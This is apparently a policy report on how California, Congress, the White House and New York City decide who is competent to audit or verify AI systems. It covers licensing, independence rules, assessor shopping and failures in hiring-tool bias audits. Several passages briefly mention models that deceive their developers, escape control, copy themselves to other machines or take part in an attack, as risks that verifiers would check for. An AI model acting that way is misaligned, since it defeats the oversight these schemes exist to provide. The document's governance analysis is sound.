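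This clause depends on the standard and does not mention who applied it, so an IVO's audit has no more formal weight than anyone else's. SB 813 gives designated bodies no other legal advantage. A body might still seek designation for its reputation, or because it expects later laws to require IVOs. In his order, Newsom asked for recommendations on that idea by November 2026.

### What registration requires

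Registering as an auditor is much easier. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies its name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any relevant certifications or accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. AB 1405 does not require an auditor to hold a certificate, or the agency to assess the procedure before issuing a registration number. The agency must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

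The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier draft that required the procedure to be detailed enough for an outsider to assess whether the auditor followed accepted best practice. Under the final version, a client comparing two registered auditors will see which standards each cites, but may not be able to tell how either works.

AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to make sure that the people on an audit collectively have the knowledge, skills and abilities to do it, including any specialised expertise the subject needs. The law rightly applies this requirement to the team as a whole. But each auditor assesses its own teams, and the agency may investigate only after somebody reports a violation. It can then remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.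 The auditor's own employees, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation, are probably the most likely to report an unqualified team, since a developer that has just received a clean report has little reason to complain.

AB 1405 lets the agency adopt additional professional standards, including standards of competence. If the agency required an examination or a trial audit, registration would be close to a licence.

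The report at the end of a covered audit must give its scope, results and supporting documents, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and describe whether the company followed its own safety standards in the areas under audit. It must also disclose its limits, including matters the auditor did not assess and important gaps in evidence or access, such as classifier logs the auditor never saw. These disclosures are useful, but an auditor who saw all the evidence does not have to disclose that it didn't understand the biology involved. The report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the auditor to send the agency a copy, so the agency won't routinely see the work that would best show whether an auditor is competent.

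### Former staff and accountants

The independence rules affect competence because so many experts have worked for AI companies. A registered auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the audited company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or took a material part in that work. Suppose an engineer who worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards leaves the company in March. This rule lets her audit Anthropic in April. She can also join an audit of OpenAI's cybersecurity in April if she had no material role in it, but she must wait until the following March to audit the biological safeguards. Other rules may still exclude her. An auditor may never evaluate its own work. It also may not take on an audit if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, which could include any OpenAI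 shares she holds.

The 2025 draft was stricter. It barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. In the final version, people may not seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. This should make it easier to recruit people with rare skills, because they give up less by becoming auditors. It also gives an auditor who hopes to work at a frontier company a reason not to displease it.

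Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its requirements on report contents, independence and skill if they follow their profession's rules. Those rules include the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which requires professional competence. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

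There is a good argument for exempting accountants, who already have examinations, ethical rules and a board that can discipline them. No other group of AI auditors has anything comparable. But an accountancy licence is poor evidence that its holder can tell when a model's capabilities have been badly elicited. The exemption also seems to cover any extra standards of competence that the agency adopts under AB 1405, so a new rule that every team auditing a biological safeguard must include a biologist might bind a small specialist firm but not a Big Four one. Accountants would then face the same requirement only if their profession adopted it under its own code.

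### How the test of competence changed

SB 813 took nearly eighteen months of amendments to reach its final form, and its versions set very different tests of who is qualified.

| Version | Who would decide | What an applicant had to show | What approval would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | A plan that ensured acceptable mitigation of risk in the AI systems it certified | Power to certify AI systems, whose developers would gain protection from injury claims |
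| January 2026 | A commission of eight with relevant skills and no direct holdings of AI shares | A similar plan, with a definition of acceptable risk, ways to measure it and targets | Power to certify AI systems, without the protection from claims |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria written by a commission of seven | Four capabilities, including verifying that a system's risk was appropriate | Recognition as a judge of whether systems went well beyond the legal minimum |
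| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Ability to assess risks, sufficient technical expertise and independence | Recognition as an expert in assessing risk |

The 2025 bill had the most demanding test. An applicant would write its own plan for auditing AI systems and dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. The Attorney General would examine the applicant's staff and methods and decide whether the plan was adequate.

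The Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, was also an odd choice to designate these bodies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of April 2025 records doubts about whether the office had the resources and technical sophistication to do it. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote that the office lacked technical expertise, and wanted a body with that expertise to make the decision. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to be designated. A coalition of advocacy groups doubted that anyone except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements. The coalition noted that the bill appeared to oblige the Attorney General to designate at least one body, even if no applicant deserved it.

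A wrong choice would have had serious consequences, because certification at first gave developers and users of an AI system a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless their misconduct was intentional. The committee gave the example of a company that ran cars on a certified driving system and ignored faults it had noticed. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued successfully. After the committee objected, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which evidence could overturn. The January version dropped the presumption too. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with good standards, and the final wording about audits is close to that position.

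The January version also addressed the doubts about the Attorney General by requiring commissioners to have the skills to evaluate applicants' plans. They could not work for AI companies or own shares in them, except through funds, and would receive $100 a day. It might have been difficult to find eight qualified people on those terms.

Another part of that version, carried over from 2025, would have tested IVOs after approval. Each IVO would have had to report every year on whether existing evaluation resources and mitigation measures were adequate for the risks it saw. The commission could then have compared different IVOs' reports on the same risks. If three reported that a biology benchmark no longer distinguished between models and a fourth still relied on it, the commission would have had a reason to look closely at the fourth. Designations would also have expired after three years,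 and the commission could have revoked one if new technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete. The enacted law has none of this, although the agency could presumably restore some of it in its own procedures.

In June, the test changed from judging the applicant's plan to judging its abilities. A body had to be able to assess a system's safety and reliability, identify foreseeable risks, verify that the system had reached and would maintain an appropriate level of risk, and decide whether it needed further monitoring. This version dropped the earlier requirement to consider the applicant's staff. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection restored that requirement through the July amendments, which introduced the words "sufficient technical expertise".

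The final changes, in August, removed the commission, the two levels of safety standards and three of the four capabilities from McNerney's bill. The most important loss was the duty to verify that a system's risk was appropriate, because an adequacy reviewer has to make that judgement. An IVO must now be able to assess risks, but the criteria do not mention judging whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Newsom's order goes a little further than the law, describing IVOs as bodies that will also recommend ways to address the risks they find.

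The final version has some advantages. Applicants must supply documents that the agency can check, and they can lose their designation for making a false statement in an application. The state no longer has to set an acceptable level of risk in advance or approve one proposed by an applicant. A mistaken designation would also do much less harm, because designation no longer shields a developer from injury claims. That makes a looser test easier to defend, but the agency would need a stricter one if a later law required developers to hire IVOs.

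### The objections to the bills

The enacted law partly addresses the Chamber's complaint that no seven people could know enough to write standards for every use of AI. It has no commission, and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could bring in far more knowledge than seven commissioners would have. But unlike the January version, the enacted law does not require the officials who will make the decisions to have any expertise.

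Other critics worried about conflicting rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). TechNet, another trade group, warned that with similar plans in Ohio and Connecticut, companies could face incompatible ideas of best practice. It objected in particular to a Californian definition of going well beyond the legal minimum. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, replied that a standing commission could update its standards as the technology changed, whereas technical rules in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

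The critics won most of this argument. The July amendments told the commission to align its work with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies had commissioned for similar purposes. In August the legislature removed the special definition. But a regulator needs some description of good work to judge who can do it well. Removing California's own standards reduced the risk of conflict with other states, but it also left the agency with less to measure applicants against.

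The industry groups' other main objection was that there was no profession to regulate. In a letter on AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to be certified experts who would face legal consequences for misconduct. The Business Software Alliance made much the same criticism and preferred impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves.

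Supporters expected the auditing profession to develop once rules were in place. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wrote that people move into new markets and that the state could help them do so. TechEquity Action expected a framework to create a body of qualified auditors, like the one that audits company accounts. The Assembly committee took the industry's letter as evidence for the bills because it suggested that the field lacked a way to decide who could audit and how to hold auditors to account.

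Both sides have a point. A shortage of auditors is a good reason not to make audits compulsory overnight, and SB 813 does not. It is a weaker reason to oppose a register, because people are unlikely to train for a profession with no recognised work. But AB 1405 only partly gives the industry groups what they asked for. It has rules on conduct and penalties for breaking them, and still no certificate of expertise that an auditor must earn. (OpenAI supported both bills, Xinhua reports, so the industry was not united against them.)

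### One application

Suppose a firm with twelve employees applies to become an IVO in the summer of 2027. Seven are machine-learning engineers, two are security specialists, and the others are a statistician, a lawyer and a manager. The firm wants to review safety plans that deal with biological weapons, so it has hired two virology professors for ten days a year each. It has tested models for three developers, one of which provides 40% of its income.

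An official can easily confirm that the professors have their degrees and contracts, and the law allows an IVO to "engage" experts rather than employ them. To judge whether twenty days is enough, the official also needs to know what the professors would be doing. If a professor spends 20 minutes on each of the 150 questions in the invented company's biology test, that takes 50 hours, or more than six working days. That leaves fewer than fourteen days for marking the model's answers, examining the safeguards and serving every other client that year.

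The firm also submits its three earlier reports, which are probably confidential and heavily redacted. Praise from the developers is weak evidence, since a developer may like a reviewer for being gentle. Stronger evidence would be that a second tester confirmed one of the firm's findings, or that a developer changed its plan because of one. The agency can ask for documents to check the application's accuracy, but an accurate account of which tests the firm ran may not show whether they were any good.

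The agency must then decide what the firm would be qualified to do. SB 813 refers to expertise in the risks of "an AI system or model" and does not divide those risks into fields. The 2025 and January versions of the bill let applicants tailor their plans to one part of the market, but the final version does not address this. If the agency gave the firm a general designation based on its biology work, the firm could then offer to judge whether a model was deceiving its developers.

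The 40% of income raises a question of independence, but the answer also affects how many competent bodies can apply. An August draft barred any financial dependence on the company under assessment. The enacted law bars operational and management dependence and requires only that financial relationships do not affect the IVO's judgement. Because there are so few frontier developers to work for, a strict ban might have excluded most specialists. The agency will have to decide how much reliance on one client is too much.

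The agency would probably learn more from a practical trial than from any of these documents. It could give every applicant the invented company's safety plan, faults included. A good applicant should notice that the 150 questions come from textbooks, that the 200 failed attacks are ten ideas in twenty wordings each, and that the company assumes its classifier and its monitor never fail on the same attack. The applicant should also explain why each fault matters. SB 813 lists only minimum criteria, so the agency appears free to set such a test. The test would show whether applicants can find known mistakes, but not whether they would see a danger that everyone else had missed.

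The agency would need people to write and mark the trial. The Department of Technology keeps an inventory of the state's own high-risk automated systems, but that work is quite different from testing frontier models. The state's public health department could presumably lend a virologist. For skill in elicitation, the agency would probably have to look outside government. The working groups are an obvious place to start, but many of their members would have an interest in the result. Academics with no such interest would be better, if the agency can pay them. The 2025 and January versions of SB 813 allowed the state to charge applicants for the cost of examining them. The enacted version does not mention fees, and the fees that auditors pay under AB 1405 can be spent only on the register.

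## Proposals to license verification bodies in California and Washington

SB 813 lets developers decide whether to hire an IVO. Ten weeks after signing it, Governor Newsom announced recommendations that would make outside verification compulsory. A bill in Congress would do the same nationally. Under the bill, only licensed bodies could judge whether the largest developers' safety plans are good enough, so the licensing authority would decide who is competent to do so. The White House has instead obtained a voluntary promise from six companies to hire outside auditors, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, wants a federal clearinghouse to choose the auditors.

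### Where the idea came from

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared outside audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that their design varied widely. It concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make algorithm developers accountable, and that much depended on the institutions around the audit.

In *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, proposes that a government set the outcomes it wants, such as a tolerable level of risk, after hearing from the public. The government would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would write the technical criteria for deciding whether a company has achieved those outcomes and then check the companies that volunteer. A company that passes would earn a seal of approval, and a state could add protection from injury claims.

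Legislators would not need to know how to test a model. A state might decide, for example, that no model should give a novice serious help in making a virus. An IVO would then choose how to test for this, such as with 150 written questions or a supervised laboratory trial, and could change the test the next year without a new law. But somebody in government must judge whether the test measures the outcome, which requires almost as much knowledge of virology as writing the test. Fathom's outline says that IVOs will lose their licences if they fail to stay independent of industry, but mentions no similar penalty for incompetence.

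Fathom took the design to a conference in Paris in February 2026, which it describes in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the theory of regulatory markets, gave the opening talk. Panellists complained that a typical evaluation tries a handful of prompts, whereas real failures can emerge over conversations of several hundred turns. Participants also ran a tabletop exercise on how regulators, developers, deployers and verifiers would deal with one another, including in a crisis. Such an exercise can expose gaps in procedure, such as nobody knowing who must warn the regulator. It is probably a poor test of whether a licenser can tell a good verifier from a bad one, because an imaginary model has no hidden flaws for a good verifier to find.

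### The federal licence

The US House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for comment in June, would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in charge of licensing. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which includes a revised version of the draft's audit provisions. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

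Under the draft, CAISI would set the qualifications for IVOs, and an applicant would submit a plan. The plan must explain how the applicant would judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, check compliance, prescribe and verify corrections, and keep its assessment methods up to date. Before granting a licence, CAISI's director must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of each category of catastrophic risk.

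This is close to the test in the 2025 version of SB 813 and has the same weakness, which is that a consultant can write an impressive plan for a firm whose staff could not carry it out. The FRONTIER Act therefore also requires the applicant to give the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. But the two findings the bill specifies for a licence concern independence and the plan, so the regulations would have to set how much those qualifications count.

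The bill also makes the IVO's job harder than most accounts of auditing suggest. It defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would save 50 lives a year through better medicine, and an IVO thinks it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 10 lives a year, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 100 lives a year and the model fails. The IVO therefore has to estimate a probability that nobody can measure to within a factor of ten, and forecast medical benefits, which none of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of doing.

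The bill improves on the draft in one respect by separating compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, both of which the draft gave to the same licensed body. Under the bill, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years must hire an outside auditor annually to check whether it follows its framework. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but no licence. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is adequate. The bill therefore requires a licence for the work in which clients and the public would find competence hardest to judge. However, a new firm founded by leading experts might fail the competence test for compliance auditors because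 it has not yet employed anyone.

Under both texts, the developer chooses the IVO, which must report at least every six months. The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, which is considerably more than some of OpenAI's assessors have. The IVO's lead partner must certify that the IVO was qualified for the work, which makes one person answerable for the claim but still leaves the IVO to assess its own qualifications.

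The government could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If it gave that work to a different IVO, it could compare two judgements of the same plan. This comparison is probably the best test of competence in either text, because it checks finished work without waiting for a disaster to reveal a mistake.

Under the draft, an IVO would lose its licence if its plan proved misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. Suppose an IVO tells the invented company that its classifier and monitor miss the same attacks, and the company does nothing. The IVO might then lose its licence over a weakness it had found. The bill instead protects an IVO that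 reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, if the developer's failure to act caused the problem.

Revocation matters a lot because both texts shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the injured person must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a firm of twelve people could hardly accept the work, since one claim could bankrupt it. But an IVO that was merely careless would have little to fear from a court, so the public would depend almost entirely on the licenser to notice the carelessness.

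### California's November recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency wrote its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in response to Governor Newsom's September order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main proposals. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

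These proposals would change the skills a Californian IVO needs. SB 813's criteria refer to systems "in operation", but a verifier would have to examine training runs, as METR is doing at OpenAI. Companies would also need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. Checking those protocols would take a security engineer rather than a biologist, because the verifier would have to know how a model might copy itself elsewhere or keep running on a machine the company had forgotten.

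The headline proposals do not specify how the state would test a verifier's skill, who would choose and pay the verifier, or how a verifier could lose its role. SB 813's criteria and removal procedures give the agency a starting point. But if the legislature makes verification compulsory without a stricter test of skill, a weak verifier could sell developers a cheap way to satisfy the law.

The agency consulted four outside experts, including Hadfield. The others were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, who have both advised the federal government on technology. They know a great deal about governing technology, the subject of the report. To examine applicants, the agency would need a different group that includes people who have tested frontier models themselves.

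The federal draft from June could also prevent much of this. For three years after taking effect, it would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California's rules on deployed models would still apply, but its requirement for verification during training probably would not. In that case, only federally approved bodies would be licensed to verify training runs.

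### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each signatory agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

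The accord sets almost no other requirements for the auditor. It specifies no qualifications and no authority to check them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company would keep its promise whether it hired METR, a Big Four accounting firm or a consultancy that had never tested a model.

"Operating as intended" is also a narrow question, close to compliance review. An auditor could confirm that the invented company's classifier blocks what its designers meant it to block without asking whether they chose the right things to block.

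The timetable makes it harder to choose a suitable auditor. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles what the auditor should check. If the standards turn out to depend on monitoring groups of AI agents, a firm that specialises in office security may be the wrong choice. An auditor who starts early could help write better standards, but would then have to judge controls it had helped design.

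An independent committee of each company's board will receive the auditor's reports, so board members will have to judge whether the auditor is competent. They may know less about testing models than the people they oversee. The accord says it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. If that happens, the auditors that companies hire this winter will have an advantage in any licensing scheme, although nobody outside the companies will have tested their skill.

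### Who assigns the assessor

Under the accord and both federal texts, the developer picks its own assessor. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh object to this in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). They propose a federal clearinghouse that would oversee auditing firms and accredit those that meet minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. The memo cites the outside auditing of public companies as a precedent, but its proposal goes further, because those companies normally choose their own auditors from the accredited firms.

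How developers are matched with IVOs matters even if every IVO is competent and honest. Suppose five licensed IVOs review the same plan. The true risk is 10 on some scale, and their scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3, because competent assessors can disagree. A randomly assigned IVO will give a score of 10 on average, but the lowest of the five scores will average about 6.5. A developer that could predict which IVO would give the lowest score, and hire it, would therefore make its risk look about a third lower than it is.

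Developers can't predict perfectly how strict a reviewer will be, but some reviewers are consistently stricter than others, and reports every six months would help developers learn which. A harder licensing examination might reduce the disagreement between IVOs, but developers could still choose among those that passed. Lenient IVOs would also win more work over time, which would give strict ones a reason to become more lenient. Fathom expects competition between IVOs to produce a race to the top, and it might if developers want the most thorough review. But developers have mixed motives, so the licenser would have to press IVOs to be strict.

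An assessor may also depend on a developer for the computing it needs. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR spent them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests that the credits changed METR's findings, but a skilled team that cannot afford such an analysis would need the next developer to provide free credits too. A common fund could pay for the computing and let the team choose another company's model, although the developer might then object to sending its logs to a rival.

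Because the clearinghouse is voluntary, a developer that fears a strict auditor can stay out. The clearinghouse must also know what each auditor is good at. If it chose at random from every body it had accredited, it might send interpretability researchers to review a biological safeguard, so it should choose at random only among bodies that are good at the task. If only two bodies can test for biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, only the other can be assigned. Neutral assignment would work best once there are several competent bodies for each kind of risk, and there are few such bodies now.

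| Scheme | Who sets the qualifications | Evidence of skill | Who assigns and pays the assessor | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's November recommendations | The Government Operations Agency, if SB 813's arrangements continue | SB 813's "sufficient technical expertise", unless a new law asks for more | Open in the headline proposals | SB 813 allows removal for conduct that casts doubt on competence |
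| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | A plan of methods that is adequate for every category of catastrophic risk; the FRONTIER Act adds staff qualifications | The developer retains the IVO | The director must revoke for obsolete methods, lost independence and other failures |
| White House accord | Each company | None specified | The company | No official permission to lose |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | A federal clearinghouse | Accreditation against minimum standards | The clearinghouse assigns; industry fees provide the money | Presumably by loss of accreditation |

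### The costs of licensing

Licensing could shrink a field that is already too small. The June draft requires a plan that covers every category of catastrophic risk, so the twelve-person biology firm in the Californian example would have to add experts on cyberattacks and on models that escape control before it could apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could subcontract that work to specialists or become a subcontractor itself, while the licensed IVO remained responsible for the whole assessment. This arrangement is close to the lead auditor that Brundage and colleagues propose, and it would make entry much easier.

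The draft would also give such a firm little reason to invest. Audits would begin within a year of enactment and continue every six months, but the requirement would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. That schedule would allow about five audits per developer. If six developers qualified, the country's IVOs would share about 30 audits in total, and each IVO would have to pay application and renewal fees. Panellists at Fathom's Paris workshop said investors were already hesitant because the market's potential to grow was unproven.

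The independence requirement could exclude more candidates than the skill requirement. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, whereas the requirement in SB 813 covers only the company under assessment. If the regulations counted free computing credits or earlier contracts as dependence, the government might have to reject the most experienced applicants.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the shortage. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to entry. The largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one with capacity to accept "an engagement". But licensing a single IVO with room for one client would start that year for every such developer. If no other IVOs were licensed, most of these developers would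 be unable to comply, and officials would be under pressure to license weaker applicants quickly.

Another common objection to licensing is that fixed criteria go out of date, since a test that is demanding in January may be useless by December. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom argues that the bill avoids this problem by licensing competing verifiers rather than writing a single testing method into law. The bill's text largely supports this argument. An IVO may depart from its plan as long as this does not materially impair its work, so it could replace a test that had become too easy without risking its licence. An IVO that kept the old test could lose its licence for using obsolete methods, but only if someone at the licenser knew the test was obsolete.

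These proposals therefore depend on the licenser's expertise. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they see federally supervised private auditors as a partial solution. But their proposed clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a politically motivated official could interfere with accreditation as easily as with testing.

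The June draft would give CAISI more resources than California's agency has. CAISI's budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and it could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. It could also form expert panels on particular risks to advise on granting and revoking licences. The FRONTIER Act keeps the panels but gives the licensing decisions to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

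CAISI would have another advantage as a licenser because, under the draft, it would also test frontier models itself. Its own staff could therefore set and mark a practical test for applicants, whereas California's agency would probably have to borrow people with that skill.

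## Audits required without a test of the auditor: New York City and Illinois

Licensing works only if the licenser can tell a good verifier from a bad one. A legislature can avoid that difficulty by requiring an audit and leaving each company to find a capable auditor. New York City has done this since July 2023 for software that helps employers decide whom to hire, and Illinois will do it for frontier developers from January 2028. New York's auditors check for racial and sex bias, which is much simpler than reviewing a developer's safety plan, but their audits have left a public record of how untested auditors work.

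### Who may audit hiring software

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool, such as a program that scores CVs, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city's rules define a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a paper by audit practitioners.

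New York City's law defines an independent auditor as a third-party expert with no financial stake in the tool's success or the employer's results (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, *Auditing Work*, 2024). Nobody checks that the auditor is an expert. The city sets no exam and keeps no list of accredited auditors, so any organisation without a financial stake can do the job.

The required calculation is easy. For each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, the auditor finds the share of applicants that the tool selects, then divides it by the share in the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 /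 0.5 = 0.8. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under the law, an employer could keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it published the audit, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

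The auditor has to make harder choices before calculating any ratios. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also leave open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision around it.

### What the studies found

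For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search for audits by 391 employers, five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that gives more weight to interviews may not need an audit, even if another employer needs one for the same software. The researchers use "null compliance" to describe cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one.

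Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, and found that they disagreed about what an auditor was. Some did the audit and wrote the report. Others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias, or certified that somebody else had done an audit properly. Two interviewees refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor must never give advice, while others saw no conflict between auditing and advising. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit because they considered it independent enough.

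The interviewees had equally varied ideas about what qualified them, citing social statistics, software engineering, occupational psychology and experience in human resources. All of these could be useful. A statistician might notice that a group is too small to support any conclusion, while a psychologist might ask whether the tool's scores are related to job performance. But an employer choosing between the two had no official guidance on which skills the audit needed.

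Finished audits are better evidence of skill than interviews. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. In some reports, the selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

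Some ratios above 1 have a reasonable explanation. Suppose three applicants belong to a very small group and the tool selects two of them, a rate of 0.67. An auditor might reasonably decide that three people are too few to serve as the benchmark and divide by the men's rate of 0.5 instead, which gives the small group a ratio of 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues attribute most of these ratios to different readings of which groups could serve as the benchmark, but the rates that contradicted the audits' own tables are harder to excuse.

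The use of "test data" was worse. The rules allow it when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. If the auditor draws everyone's score from the same random distribution, each large group will do about equally well, whatever the real tool does, so the audit would clear almost any tool. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one. (Employers can keep a bad audit to themselves, so the auditor may have been stricter than its published work suggests.)

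Missing data affected careful auditors too. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In the example, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, the rate would be 60 out of 120, or 0.5, and the ratio would be 1. The reported ratio of 0.8 is therefore consistent with either clear evidence of bias or none. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

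The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI is one of the firms that carry out bias audits.)

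This comparison measures the regulator's competence rather than the auditors', but a department that had trouble noticing missing audits was also unlikely to notice bad ones.

### Which failures better auditors could have prevented

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that helped run the interviews, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside auditing. Most of the reasons had little to do with the auditors' skill.

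| Failure | Main cause | Would a test of auditors have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Few employers published audits | Scope: employers decide whether the law covers their tools | No |
| Many applicants' race or sex was unknown | Data: applicants or employers had not supplied it | A little, since a good auditor would explain how much the gap mattered |
| The city missed most of the possible violations that the Comptroller found | Enforcement: the department relied on complaints and checked poorly | No |
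| Employers could keep using tools with low ratios | Design: the law has no pass mark | No |
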